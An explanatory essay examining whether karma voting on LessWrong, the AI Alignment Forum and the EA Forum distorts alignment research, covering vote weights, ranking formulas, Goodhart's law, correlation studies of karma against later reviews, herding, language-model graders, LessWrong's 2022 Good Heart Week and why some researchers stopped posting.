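# Do LessWrong and EA Forum votes distort alignment research?

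## How votes become karma, and what karma decides

LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum and the EA Forum are discussion websites that rank writing by karma, a score built from readers' votes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, founded LessWrong in 2009 as a place to practise better reasoning. The EA Forum serves effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. The Alignment Forum, which the LessWrong team launched in 2018, is for specialists in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act on the aims and values people intend. The voting rules are nearly the same on all three.

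A good deal of alignment research appears on these sites first, and some of it appears nowhere else. One reason is that Yudkowsky set up LessWrong as the property of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early alignment organisation, and people interested in the subject gathered there. The other is speed. The AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!* (2021) argues that a forum with immediate publication and ratings from many readers would serve a young field better than journals or conferences, and likens those ratings to peer review. The quality of the ratings therefore matters a great deal.

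Some alignment researchers say that karma favours accessible, topical or agreeable posts over substance, and that it pulls research toward whatever is popular. This complaint combines the claim that karma measures research value badly with the claim that researchers change their work because of it. The first could easily be true without the second, if researchers mostly ignore karma.

### From a vote to a score

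A reader clicks once to cast a normal upvote or downvote on a post or comment. Holding the button down, or double-tapping on a phone, casts a strong vote, which usually counts for more. (Comments also have an agreement vote, which doesn't affect karma.) LessWrong's guidance is to upvote what you want to see more of and downvote what you want to see less of. This is a looser standard than correctness or importance, and readers interpret it differently. Some vote toward the total they think a post deserves, so they don't upvote a good joke that already has plenty of karma.

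The weight of each vote depends on the voter's own karma. LessWrong's *Vote strength* page gave these weights as of November 2025, and the EA Forum's *Vote strength* page has the same ones:

| Voter's karma, at least | Normal vote | Strong vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 250 | 1 | 4 |
| 500 | 1 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 6 |
| 2,500 | 2 | 7 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 8 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 9 |
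| 25,000 | 2 | 10 |
| 50,000 | 2 | 11 |
| 75,000 | 2 | 12 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13 |
| 175,000 | 2 | 14 |
| 250,000 | 2 | 15 |
| 500,000 | 2 | 16 |

The weight of a strong vote rises roughly with the logarithm of karma, according to the EA Forum team's user guide. A strong vote is worth 6 points at 1,000 karma, 9 at 10,000 and 13 at 100,000. The software does not limit how often users vote strongly, so someone with 100 karma who always does so adds 3 points per vote, more than a veteran who casts only normal votes.

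The site then adds the weighted votes together. In an EA Forum debate about vote weights, one participant worked through what this can do to a comment. Three readers cast strong downvotes worth 9, 8 and 7, and nine readers cast normal upvotes worth 2 each:

(9 × 2) − (9 + 8 + 7) = 18 − 24 = −6

Nine of the twelve voters liked the comment, but its score is −6. If every vote had counted for 1, it would be +6. Anyone whose normal vote is worth 2 has a strong vote worth at least 6, so if two of the nine had used strong votes, the score would have been at least +2. But the site doesn't show separate counts of upvotes and downvotes, so they had no easy way of knowing that three people were overruling them.

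Adding up votes also loses information, even when all votes weigh the same. A post that divides 80 voters, with 50 upvotes and 30 downvotes, gets the same score of 20 as a post with 20 upvotes and no downvotes. If every vote were worth 1, a reader who can see the number of votes could tell the two apart, because 80 votes and a score of 20 can only mean 50 up and 30 down. That calculation doesn't work when votes weigh between 1 and 16, so the vote count is only a rough guide to how contested a post was.

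### What the score decides

The most direct effect of karma is on visibility. LessWrong's Latest list, the traditional core of its Frontpage, uses the ranking method of Hacker News, a technology news forum. In outline, a post's rank depends on

karma ÷ (age + c)^g

where c and g are constants that the site's developers choose. If g were 1 and c small enough to ignore, a post with 100 karma after twenty hours would rank level with a post that had 50 karma after ten. Early votes therefore matter a great deal. They keep a post in front of readers who can vote on it again, while the same votes arriving a week later do little for its position.

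LessWrong has since made this matter less. *Enriched tab is now the default LW Frontpage experience for logged-in users* describes a list drawn half from Latest and half from a recommendation engine, which picks posts based on what each reader has clicked on, read and voted on. About half of the engine's picks had to be more than a year old. The LessWrong team called the change experimental, so the mix may have changed by late 2026. Moderators also curate a few posts each week and email them to a list that had more than 30,000 subscribers in January 2025.

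Under LessWrong's published default settings, the Latest list neither boosts nor penalizes AI posts, but it ranks posts tagged Rationality or World Modeling (the tag for posts on how the world works) as though they had 10 extra karma. Readers can override these defaults with their own filters. A new AI post with 35 karma thus ranks level with an equally new Rationality post with 25. The team had previewed a change of this kind in *So, geez there's a lot of AI content these days*, out of concern that AI would crowd out everything else. The extra 10 karma can help a post with a modest score, but it makes little difference against a post with 200. AI remains the site's largest subject by far, with 20,017 posts under its tag in August 2026, compared with 8,043 for World Modeling and 5,966 for Rationality.

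On the EA Forum, karma can also work as a threshold. In *The Featured page*, the forum's team announced an experimental homepage where moderators choose most of the posts. The old Frontpage moved to a tab called "New & Upvoted". Nearly every post above 100 karma is also featured, but community posts (those about the effective altruism movement itself) and announcements or updates from organisations do not qualify this way. The team expected moderators to add about six posts a week and about two more to qualify through karma.

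A user's score is the sum of the karma on everything they have posted. This rewards volume, since two hundred comments at 5 points each earn as much as ten posts at 100. A commenter on the EA Forum post *Revisiting the karma system* thought this gave too much credit to quantity and suggested also taking account of a user's average vote. A high total brings some privileges. On LessWrong, for example, users need 2,000 karma to moderate the comments under their own Frontpage posts. LessWrong also automatically limits how often heavily downvoted users can post.

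An author's karma total also sets the weight of their future votes, so people who write what high-karma users like gain voting power themselves. On the EA Forum, high-karma users also get a small head start because each new post begins with its author's own strong upvote, worth 9 points for someone with 10,000 karma and 1 for a newcomer. Vote weight grows only logarithmically with karma, which limits this feedback, though users still dispute whether it should grow with karma at all.

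### The Alignment Forum's separate count

The Alignment Forum uses the same karma system with far fewer voters. In 2021 it had between 50 and 100 members, who came from organisations such as DeepMind, OpenAI and MIRI or collaborated with them. Members can post and comment without review. Working on alignment professionally does not guarantee membership, and the AI Alignment Forum team said it would usually admit someone only after several existing members were excited by their work. An administrator, replying to *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership*, wrote that the team accepts almost no applications and instead sends out invitations in rounds. In another thread, *How does one get invited to the Alignment Forum*, a moderator wrote that people usually get in by writing LessWrong comments good enough for promotion, already being known for good alignment work, or attending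 certain events.

Everything on the Alignment Forum appears automatically on LessWrong, but only some LessWrong posts and comments appear on the Alignment Forum. Under the 2021 rules, any Alignment Forum member can promote a post or comment from LessWrong. At one stage, only eight moderators and administrators could move a post, though other members could suggest one. Since August 2021, non-members have also been able to submit work directly. Their submissions go up on LessWrong at once, and reviewers decide within three days whether to accept them on the Alignment Forum, giving at least a sentence of explanation if they refuse. Reviewers may consider the reaction on LessWrong, particularly if Alignment Forum members have joined the discussion. LessWrong's readers therefore have some influence over what reaches the Alignment Forum, even though they can't vote there.

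A post that appears on both LessWrong and the Alignment Forum has two scores. Votes by Alignment Forum members change both, while all other votes change only the LessWrong score. LessWrong shows the two side by side, marking Alignment Forum karma with an omega, and the Alignment Forum shows only its own. The scores allow a rough comparison between the preferences of vetted researchers and those of the wider readership, because members' votes count toward both totals and a researcher's vote is a quick judgment, much less thorough than a referee's report.

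### Goodhart's law

The usual theoretical case against karma rests on Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure tends to stop being a good measure when it becomes a target. LessWrong's *Goodhart's Law* page illustrates this with a story about a Soviet factory that was judged by how many shoes it made and so made many tiny, useless ones.

The LessWrong team ran into Goodhart's law while building its recommendation engine. In early tests, readers clicked on posts 20 to 30% more often than a control group did, but this was because the engine was showing them the posts with the most clickbait-like titles. Votes did little to correct the problem, because readers seemed to vote on those posts at least as much as on others. The team made the engine rotate its recommendations and include older posts, and accepted a lower click rate.

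Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at MIRI, divided Goodhart's law into four kinds in *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017). In regressional Goodhart, picking whatever scores highest on an imperfect measure also selects for luck and anything else that raises the score without adding value. In extremal Goodhart, a measure that tracks value over the ordinary range stops tracking it at the far end, so the highest scorers can be a different sort of thing from those that are merely good. In causal Goodhart, the measure and the value are correlated only because they share a cause, so raising the measure does not raise the value. In adversarial Goodhart, people with their own goals learn what scores well and game the measure, which destroys its correlation with value.

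A little algebra shows how the regressional kind would work on karma. Suppose a post's karma K is the sum of its research value V and everything else that attracts votes, E, with both measured from their averages, normally distributed and independent of each other. The best estimate of value given karma is then

K × var(V) ÷ (var(V) + var(E))

where var stands for variance. If value and everything else vary equally, a post 40 points above average in karma is, on the best guess, only 20 points above average in value. Nobody has done anything wrong in this example, and no author need even have looked at a score. Extremal Goodhart can likewise mislead a reader who simply works down the list of top posts. The causal and adversarial kinds need somebody to act on the score, and they are closer to what critics have in mind when they say that karma changes research.

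### What the distortion claim has to show

For karma to distort alignment research, a chain of three links has to hold.

Votes can distort alignment research only if they diverge from its value in a consistent direction. Random error would make karma less informative without favouring any kind of work, whereas consistently higher scores for broadly interesting posts would push researchers toward writing them. If votes did track value, researchers who chased karma would be helping the field. Testing whether they do requires a separate judgement of value, such as expert review or an assessment made years later, which is hard to get in a field whose members disagree about which approaches could work at all. Stated preferences offer a weak check. The AI Alignment Forum team asked 34 early users how often they wanted to see various kinds of post, on a scale from 1 to 5. New theoretical research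 scored 4.4 and new machine-learning research 4.2, compared with 3.7 for clearer explanations of existing work and 2.2 for typical forecasting of advanced AI. If karma consistently ranked these kinds of post in a different order, that would at least show that votes differ from what these readers said they wanted.

For votes to distort research, researchers also have to respond to them. Authors might write more of what scored well, and readers might form their idea of what matters from what they see on the Frontpage. The effect on readers probably matters most for newcomers who have no supervisor or research group to tell them otherwise. But many alignment researchers get their salaries and reputations from laboratories, universities and grant-makers, which have their own ways of judging work, so they can carry on as before despite a low score.

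Finally, for the distortion claim to hold, researchers' response to votes has to change what they study. For example, a researcher might drop a technical problem because three posts about it sank, or take up a fashionable one because the first post on it did well. An author who rewrites a title because plain titles do well, or gives up on the forum and sends the same paper to a conference, is still doing the same research. Enough researchers would also have to change topics to shift the balance of the whole field, including the part that never posts on these sites.

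## What votes reward

### Breadth

Two members of the EA Forum's team have argued that votes drift away from a post's value. Most people who vote on a post vote it up, they pointed out, so its karma depends heavily on how many readers feel able to vote at all. Suppose every vote is worth 1, and 300 people vote on a post about how the effective altruism movement runs itself. If 70% vote it up and the rest vote it down, it scores 210 − 90 = 120. A technical post about malaria trials that gets upvotes from all 60 of the specialists who vote on it scores 60. The first post gets twice as much karma, and therefore more visibility, even though 30% of its voters disliked it.

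In 2022 the ten posts with the most karma on the EA Forum were all Community posts, although Community posts received less than a third of the year's karma. The team members wrote that people who want to judge the forum often start with its top posts and so get a skewed picture of it. Extra visibility is unlikely to explain the result, because the forum already ranked Community posts lower on its Frontpage. But 2022 was unusual because FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was among effective altruism's largest donors, collapsed that November, which gave readers good reason to care about the movement's affairs.

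The same thing can happen within a subject. One team member gave the example of the forum's font. A post that just asks whether other people dislike the font will often get more engagement than one that cites five studies on dyslexia, because few readers feel qualified to argue about the studies.

None of this concerns alignment research directly. Posts that appear on both forums give a rough idea of how much the audience matters there, since the text is the same and the voters differ. An EA Forum user took 189 such posts from March to September 2025 and estimated how much LessWrong karma went with each 100 points of EA Forum karma:

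| Topic | Posts | LessWrong karma per 100 on the EA Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity and rationality | 20 | 161 |
| AI safety: risks, predictions, scenarios | 71 | 151 |
| AI safety: jobs, advice and other practical matters | 31 | 97 |
| AI safety: news and facts | 32 | 81 |
| Choosing causes and maximizing impact | 24 | 43 |
| Other causes, mostly animal welfare and biosecurity | 11 | 35 |

An AI safety post about risks or scenarios did nearly twice as well on LessWrong as a news post with the same EA Forum score. The category included every AI safety post that wasn't news or a practical notice, even a detailed critique of the models behind the AI 2027 forecast, so the difference may not reflect a taste for speculation. The user also warned that a few outliers strongly influenced the results.

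Some readers don't think it's a problem that votes reward broad appeal. One replied to the EA Forum team that they take a high score as a sign that a post is interesting and accessible to a general reader, which is what they want to know when choosing what to read. Most readers couldn't judge the quality of a specialist post. The team member who answered largely agreed about the purpose, saying that karma is mainly for ordering the Frontpage and suggesting what to read, and that a post that is 1,000 times as useful needn't have 1,000 times the karma. The worry was that useful posts weren't reaching the people who would value them.

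Another commenter objected that there is no general reader, only many readers with different interests. They would rather see ten high-quality posts, three of them relevant to their interests, than ten mediocre posts that were all relevant. Karma's defender thought this was a false choice because high-karma posts are seldom mediocre. In their view, the more common mistake is that good posts score low because they are technical or because few people saw them. If that is right, high karma is a decent sign that a post is worth reading, but readers who skip low-karma posts will miss some good ones.

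### Length and effort

A LessWrong commenter once claimed that it is hard for a post there to get a high score unless it is long, even when its point would fit in a paragraph or two. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who publishes much of his work on the site, replied with examples from his own posts. He had recently worked full-time for about a month on two posts about social status, which earned 71 and 36 karma. He then wrote three posts in a few hours each, and they scored higher on average, with 57, 60 and 121. He said this was because a month's work fills a post with technical detail that is dull to read, while a quick post consists of stories, rants and wild speculation.

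Byrnes also plotted karma against word count, and his impression was that length alone earns little. He thought posts earn karma by having a clickbait title, covering a current controversy, being easy to read and reaching a conclusion that the site's regulars already like. A comprehensive literature review, which a journal's referees would welcome, counts against a post.

Figures from the EA Forum seem to support the commenter. One user counted an average of 1,235 words per post there, and 2,600 for posts with at least 125 karma. Both sides could be right, because Byrnes was comparing posts by a single author, whereas the EA Forum averages cover the whole site, including short questions and announcements that may attract few votes. Authors with a following may also write longer posts.

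Byrnes's pattern doesn't hold for everyone, either. When a blogger wrote about why quick posts so often do better than careful ones, one LessWrong user replied that their own most laborious posts were nearly always their most popular. A more prolific writer listed scores that fit neither pattern. Three high-effort posts had earned 336, 295 and 241 karma, but three other high-effort posts had earned 57, 44 and 2, and one quick post had earned 163. The writer had aimed all three of the highest-scoring posts specifically at LessWrong readers.

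These are small samples of people recalling their own work, so they can't establish how effort relates to karma, but they suggest that fit with the audience matters more than hours spent. This may put technical alignment work at a disadvantage, because the detail that makes a post useful to specialists can also put off most potential voters.

### Agreement and reasoning

Once or twice a month, Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, came across a popular post on the EA Forum or LessWrong whose reasoning he thought was basically wrong, with errors the author could have caught using what they already knew. Sometimes he wrote a comment explaining the mistake, but doing this every time took too long, so he warned readers not to rely on karma as a strong signal of good reasoning.

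An EA Forum user randomly sampled 20 high-karma posts and guessed that Shah would find significant problems in about 30% of such posts, with a 90% interval from 10% to 50%. This is one person's reading of a small sample, with no comparison group. If 60% of low-karma posts had similar problems, karma would be a useful filter.

Commenters disagreed about why badly reasoned posts do well. One thought that readers upvote weak arguments when they like the conclusion. Shah thought that readers mostly fail to notice the weakness. He had some evidence for this, since a post's karma sometimes began to fall after he critiqued it, which suggests that voters hadn't noticed the flaws until he pointed them out.

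Voters on the Alignment Forum can miss things too. One LessWrong post, later promoted to the Alignment Forum, described work by a DeepMind group under the neuroscientist Matt Botvinick. The group trained a neural network on a series of related tasks by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network's weights according to the rewards it earns. The network kept improving even after the researchers froze its weights, so it seemed to have acquired its own learning algorithm. Some readers took this as evidence for mesa-optimization, in which training produces a system that itself searches for ways to reach a goal, possibly not the one its designers intended. The post reached 58 karma on the Alignment Forum, the highest score there at the time.

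Shah objected that the result followed from elementary theory. The tasks were bandit problems, in which an agent chooses repeatedly among several levers without knowing which gives the most reward. To do well, an agent must try the levers, keep track of the results and then favour the best one. You can reasonably call that dependence on history learning, but nobody who knew the theory should have been surprised or changed their mind about mesa-optimization. He aimed the criticism at the Alignment Forum score because he didn't expect ordinary LessWrong readers to know the theory.

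A defender of the post replied that the researchers themselves had been surprised, and nearly all of them had published on machine learning before. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, agreed with Shah that the result was not new evidence but had upvoted the post anyway, so an upvote needn't mean that the voter misread it. Shah still thought there was a 98% chance that most upvoters had missed the point. The moderator who had curated the post stopped endorsing it, explaining that they had relied mostly on two colleagues' judgment, partly because they had seen little disagreement. Limiting votes to vetted researchers evidently doesn't guarantee that many of them have checked the argument.

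Some critics go further and say that LessWrong favours people who share its prevailing worries about AI, but dissenting posts have done well there. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) attacked a standard argument that AI systems' abilities will suddenly leap ahead, as human abilities did. Pope argued that the human leap had causes peculiar to evolution, in which each generation loses almost everything the last one learned. The post had 149 karma on LessWrong and 44 on the Alignment Forum. Another post, which offered a bet against people who expect advanced AI soon, got more than three times the karma of any other post that day. One EA Forum user had the opposite complaint, that critiques and drama get too much karma there.

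But people cite these dissenting posts because they succeeded. They show that a dissenting post can score well, though they don't show whether dissenters have to argue better than other writers to get the same score. Testing this would require comparing posts of similar quality that reach opposite conclusions.

### Karma and later judgments

A few people have compared posts' karma with how readers or evaluators later rated them. One user did this for about 75 posts that reached the final vote in LessWrong's Annual Review of posts from 2018. The correlation between karma and the Review vote was 0.355, or 0.425 without one post that voters had marked down heavily because of who wrote it. Karma therefore accounted for only 13 to 18% of the variation in Review votes.

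The relation was fairly clear up to about 150 karma and hard to see above that. One reader suspected that popular posts had picked up extra votes because they were popular, while another blamed three outliers at the top. Scores from the two halves of 2018 also weren't quite comparable, because the voting rules changed in June and every vote before then had counted at the voter's full strength.

Nathan Young made a similar comparison for the EA Forum's Decade Review, in which users scored older posts from −9 to +9. Young compared the Review's top 150 posts with the top 371 by karma, adjusted for the forum's growth, and found a correlation of 0.47 between the two rankings. But more than half of the 150 weren't among the 371, and Young gave each missing post a karma rank of 1,000, so the result depends a good deal on an arbitrary number. Young called the result a passing grade that needed more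 investigation.

Grilo (2022), in *What is the relationship between impact and EA Forum karma?*, used one person's estimates of value instead of a poll. Sempere, in *Relative Impact of the First 10 EA Forum Prize Winners*, had estimated what each winning post was worth in "quality-adjusted research papers", a unit in which 1 stands for a particularly valuable paper. Grilo took the midpoint of each estimate and compared it with karma for eight posts, trying four shapes for the relation:

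| Form of karma | Correlation with estimated value | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithm | 0.445 | 0.269 |
| Square root | 0.440 | 0.276 |
| Karma itself | 0.433 | 0.284 |
| Square | 0.416 | 0.305 |

A p-value of 0.269 means that if karma and value were unrelated, eight posts would show a correlation at least this strong about 27% of the time. A standard 95% confidence interval around the correlation of 0.445 runs from roughly −0.4 to 0.9, which rules out very little. Sempere also warned that the estimates were uncertain by several orders of magnitude and advised readers not to take them too seriously.

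Grilo then used the fit to predict karma from value and got implausible answers. The predictions were 67.0 karma for a thoughtful comment, 67.3 for a good blog post and 475 for a particularly valuable paper, which Grilo thought deserved roughly 10,000. Grilo attributed these predictions to the logarithmic fit, but they match the fit to karma itself. The logarithmic fit gives about 4,300 for the paper, though it does no better at separating the comment from the blog post.

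All three comparisons found correlations between about 0.35 and 0.5, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. In both Reviews, many of the voters probably came from the group whose votes had produced the karma, so any bias in that group's taste would skew both scores. People also mostly vote for what they have read, and high-karma posts get more readers. Both effects push the correlation up. Selection probably pushes it down, because posts that reach a final vote or win a prize are mostly good, and a correlation that is strong across good and bad posts can be weak among good ones. The true correlation could be well above or below these figures.

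If the correlation between karma and value were about 0.45, value would account for about a fifth of the variation in karma. By the earlier formula for regressional Goodhart, a post 40 points above average in karma would be about 8 points above average in value, rather than 20.

Replying to Grilo, Evan Gaensbauer raised the more basic problem that people disagree about what counts as impact. Someone concerned mainly with invertebrate suffering may find that the most valuable posts have below-average karma, because few other readers share that concern. Alignment researchers who favour an unpopular approach are in much the same position.

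When LessWrong's team broke down the votes in its Review of posts from 2020, the results differed between groups of voters. Among all users, a post on microCOVID, a tool for estimating the risk of catching Covid-19 from everyday activities, won by a wide margin. Among Alignment Forum members, a draft report on AI timelines, meaning how soon transformative AI might arrive, had a substantial lead. Among users with at least 1,000 karma, the top four posts finished close together. Even when a team member gave those users three times the weight of everyone else, microCOVID finished far ahead.

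Researchers and general readers preferred different work, but neither group was necessarily wrong. Almost anyone could use a Covid calculator in 2020, while a long report on AI timelines mattered most to people who worked on AI. Both groups cast these votes in the Review, long after publication, so first impressions alone don't explain the difference.

### Herding

Readers can see a post's score before they vote, so early votes may influence later ones. One EA Forum user admitted to a habit of voting in the same direction as the existing score. Others in the discussion did the opposite. A moderator there said they might downvote a short post at 60 karma but would leave it alone at 1, since it didn't deserve a negative score.

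The best evidence on whether voters follow earlier votes or correct them comes from a different website. In an experiment published in 2013, covering about 101,000 comments on a social news site, Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor gave randomly chosen comments a fake upvote or downvote as soon as they appeared. The first person to see a comment with a fake upvote was 32% more likely to upvote it than the first viewer of an untouched comment, and the comments with fake upvotes ended up with ratings 25% higher on average. Because the comments were chosen at random, better writing can't explain the difference. Fake downvotes had no lasting effect on average, because other users corrected them.

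The size of the effect varied by subject, so the 25% figure may not carry over to alignment posts. If something similar happens on the EA Forum, it helps established authors, whose posts begin with a small head start. Apart from that, herding mostly adds luck, since two equally good posts can end up with very different scores depending on who happened to see them first.

### Language models as judges

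Alejandro Botas, working with Brooks, had language models read every fourth EA Forum post since the start of 2024 and grade its "epistemic quality", roughly how well it reasons and uses evidence, from 1 to 10. Among OpenAI's GPT-5 models, which newer models have since overtaken, the stronger models' grades tracked karma more closely. More detailed instructions also brought the grades closer to karma. Botas took this as a sign that the grades partly reflected real quality. Quality grades also predicted karma better than controversy grades did, while controversy grades better predicted the number of comments. This is weak evidence against the idea that karma mainly follows controversy.

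One commenter suspected that the models were responding to tone and complicated language, which voters may also like. Another noticed that a news update with job listings had received a particularly high quality grade. Using these results to defend karma is also circular, because Botas checked the grades against karma.

In a separate test, a blogger had two of Anthropic's Claude models rank 57 essays from a contest run by the writer Scott Alexander. The models' average ranking had a correlation of 0.76 with that of Alexander's readers. Models can therefore predict readers' opinions fairly well, at least for contest entries, but the dispute is over whether those opinions are a good measure of quality. Botas thought the best check would be to recruit philosophers to grade the same posts by the same criteria as the models.

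## Whether karma changes what alignment researchers do

### Good Heart Week

For a week in April 2022, LessWrong paid its users for upvotes. The scheme began on 1 April as a joke about Goodhart's law. The team announced that it had found that karma was highly correlated with value, so it was replacing karma with Good Heart Tokens worth a dollar each. The next day it said that it really would pay, and that the scheme would run through 7 April. This is the closest thing to an experiment on how people write when they have more reason than usual to want votes.

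*Replacing Karma with Good Heart Tokens (Worth $1!)* set out the rules. Users earned tokens only when existing accounts voted on their new posts and comments, and votes for their own work did not count. At launch nobody could earn more than 600 tokens, and anyone with fewer than 25 got nothing. On 2 April the team made a vote on a post worth four times as many tokens as a vote on a comment, then reduced the multiple to three that afternoon. A leaderboard at the top of the site showed who had earned the most.

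Some people gamed the system on the first day. The moderators accused three users of trading votes and fined them 1,000 tokens each as part of the joke. After an appeal, they reduced the fine to 50 tokens for two of them. When the scheme was extended to a week, the team banned voting rings and fundraising.

Gordon Seidoh Worley, a long-standing LessWrong writer, was in fourth place near the end of the week and explained how he got there. On 1 April he had promised to pay out at least $1,000 in a donation lottery, so he wanted to earn back as much of it as he could. Most of his posts were about software engineering, his day job. He stuck to uncontroversial subjects he already knew well, wrote from personal experience and spent only an hour or two on each post. He ruled out AI safety and Zen because they would interest too few readers, and people probably don't upvote what they don't understand.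 He could usually get 10 to 20 upvotes per post, worth $30 to $60 at three tokens a vote, even if every vote had the minimum weight.

Worley worked out what voters wanted and dropped AI safety as a topic because of it, which is close to what critics of karma fear. But he wasn't giving up any research. He was writing things he wouldn't normally have thought worth the effort, and he meant to go back to his usual subjects. He also suspected that he wouldn't have made the leaderboard if more of the site's best-known authors had tried.

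The money also led people to publish work they had been holding back. One user published so many old drafts that they hit the site's limit of five in a day. Another wrote a new post, published a draft from the year before and then wrote up an idea they had had for months. They waited until just after 2 a.m. to publish that last post so that it would appear in the next day's list. A third author said the extension would improve their posts, because they could now spend a few days on drafts they had been tempted to rush out. One reader was overwhelmed by the number of brilliant articles, while another later thought the week had encouraged a lot of bad ones.

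Other people became less willing to take part. Some didn't want to look as if they were after money, or felt uncomfortable commenting. One said that a downvote now felt like taking money away from someone. Another pointed out that the scheme gave users with good reputations a reason to avoid risky comments. One considered leaving the site because the moderators planned to check votes for cheating.

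The organisers never meant the payments to last. They expected that many months of them would harm the site's culture by attracting people with different motives, who would then also vote. A flat rate per vote may also make several modest posts pay better than one ambitious post for the same effort. One user reckoned that a 100-karma post took far more than $100 worth of effort, and another thought a 200-karma post was more than twice as hard to write as a 100-karma one. Ordinary karma totals add up in the same way, but without payment.

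The week shows that some authors know what voters like and will write it for money. It can't show how much they do this for karma alone. Everyone got the offer at once, so there was no comparison group, and a week is too short for anyone to change a research programme. Cash may have a stronger effect than karma because it is worth more, or a weaker one because it puts some people off.

Points seem to have some effect even without the money. In a discussion of *LW Update 2018-07-01* (2018), one of the people building the site argued that nobody would post without some reward, and that karma existed to be part of that reward. During Good Heart Week, one user thought the leaderboard was a stronger incentive than the dollars. Another remembered that an older leaderboard, which ranked users by karma over the past 30 days, had motivated them to post about once a month. But these effects are on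 how much people post, not on what they study.

### Staying away

In 2019 Wei Dai, an independent alignment researcher, went to a retreat with many others in the field. He found that the vast majority of them posted and commented on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum much less than he would have liked, or not at all. He didn't get a chance to ask them why, so he listed ten guesses in *Disincentives for participating on LW/AF* (2019). Three were about votes: getting downvotes, getting fewer upvotes than you feel you deserve, and feeling you have lost a debate because the other person got more upvotes. The others included harsh criticism, slow replies, the effort of writing and the risk of leaving a public record of being wrong.

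One researcher who replied put karma at the top of their own list, saying it interfered with their intuitive motivations and their taste in research. They didn't want to drift toward the average taste on LessWrong, which they didn't think was very good. They thought the field would gain more from newcomers who found their own way into alignment than from people who followed what was popular on the site. They also objected to the Alignment Forum's badges and separate karma, which they thought marked its members as officially approved experts. To them, the membership seemed to represent one school of thought much better than the field as a whole.

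An EA Forum user made the same complaint about karma in such similar terms that it may have been the same person. This user sometimes hesitated to write something because they expected downvotes. They hid karma on all comments and found that they lost little information, since they could usually predict which comments would do well.

At least one researcher felt that votes were affecting their judgment, but they responded by distancing themselves from the votes, so this isn't evidence that votes changed their research.

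Researchers also stayed away for several reasons unrelated to karma. The alignment researchers Rohin Shah and Alex Turner moved one discussion from the comments to private messages. Shah estimated that they came to understand each other about five times faster that way, mainly because they could reply at once and didn't have to justify every remark to onlookers. Another commenter thought that talking in person was a better use of time. Someone else posted less because posting made them obsessively check for replies.

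Critical comments drive some people off too. Duncan Sabien's *Killing Socrates* complains about how some commenters pick at other people's posts. A user who republished the essay anonymously on the EA Forum said that, despite having more than 2,500 karma, they had more or less stopped posting on both sites for exactly the reasons it gives.

Turner eventually left LessWrong and moved all 120 of his posts to his own website, where he writes as TurnTrout. He said that LessWrong and parts of its community fell short of his standards for discourse, truth-seeking, charity and community health, but he didn't mention karma.

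People were still arguing about writers leaving LessWrong in 2025. In a comment on *sunwillrise's Shortform* (2024), a user named more than ten well-known writers who had left or become less active, including Dai, Turner and Quintin Pope. Gwern, an essayist on the list, replied that no feature or set of features could make him write mainly on LessWrong again. He said he now had more he wanted to write, got less out of arguing, and could design his own site to suit each piece. Ben Pace, a member of the LessWrong team, thought the obvious explanation was that most people don't keep up a blog for ten years.

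When researchers stay away, the forum changes, even though their own work may not. If those who dislike what it upvotes are more likely to leave, the remaining voters will agree with one another more, and newcomers will see a narrower range of work. This could happen even if karma were only a small part of anyone's reason for leaving. However, many of the researchers at Dai's retreat still read some of the posts on the forums.

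### Presentation

Shah's own complaint was that readers of LessWrong and the Alignment Forum mostly shared a set of assumptions that he didn't. He called it "viewpoint X" because he couldn't define it exactly, though it was close to the outlook people associated with MIRI. People who held it put a lot of weight on extremely superintelligent systems and on utility functions, which assign a number to how good each outcome is. They also favoured precision over robustness to errors, and expected any idea to connect to a full solution through a series of logical steps.

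Dai asked Shah whether he saw this in the votes, the posts or the replies, and Shah said all three. Shah looked at about the last 20 posts on the Alignment Forum, set aside the newsletters and a retrospective, and classed all the rest as viewpoint X.

His example for the votes was his own Value Learning sequence, a series of posts on whether and how AI systems should learn what humans value. Chapter 3 contained the view he wanted to get across. He knew it wouldn't fit well with viewpoint X, so he wrote the first two chapters to help readers with that viewpoint see why somebody might hold his. Chapter 3 still got fewer upvotes than most of the earlier posts. So did the Chapter 1 posts on misspecification, the problem that a system's model of human behaviour may be wrong.

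Some of this would have happened whatever the audience believed, because readers drop out of a long series before the end. But that can't explain why the misspecification posts did worse than Chapter 2, which came after them. The misspecification posts may have been harder to read or less novel, so the scores don't prove that readers voted against a viewpoint. Shah also acknowledged that he couldn't see who had voted.

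In this case, Shah changed how he presented his argument, spending two chapters preparing readers he expected to be unsympathetic, but he still published the third chapter. The extra work may well have improved the argument, since it forced him to explain assumptions his colleagues already shared. It also took time, and a less patient author might have left the third chapter out. Shah told Dai that he planned to keep posting, although the lack of people with similar views discouraged him. He already had conversations with such people elsewhere, many of them at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at the University of California, Berkeley.

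Good Heart Week also changed how Worley planned to write. He concluded that he should dramatically lower his bar for posting, because votes would sort good posts from bad, and that careful editing gained him little. He even wondered whether editing had been making his posts worse. He could apply these lessons to any subject, but a habit of writing quickly could eventually steer him towards subjects that suit it.

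### Topics

A LessWrong commenter argued that if a field is bad at judging its own work, people may stop aiming to do good research and aim instead to do research that others recognise as good. High-status researchers decide what counts as good, and people join them by doing the kind of work that already counts and holding similar beliefs. A narrow idea of good research could then become entrenched without anyone intending it, even if nobody looked at karma scores.

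Another critic thought that LessWrong and the Alignment Forum were especially exposed to this because they lack the established standards of machine learning. The critic believed that researchers there gain status by announcing new research directions, coining attractive terms and using mathematics that looks impressive but is too low-level to support a useful claim. Publishing quickly was also thought to help, because the field is growing fast and there is a lot of status to gain.

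The commenter who described the feedback loop drew on criticisms that Turner had made in the thread *How do you feel about LessWrong these days*. Turner thought that alignment researchers had got almost nothing done before about 2022, and that much of the progress since then had happened elsewhere. He said he had several times convinced someone of a claim, and that a second, unpopular claim followed from it, but the person still rejected the second claim. He also thought that much alignment theory was shielded from being proved wrong, because many of its central ideas made no predictions that could be tested until AI had already begun to advance at a dangerous speed.

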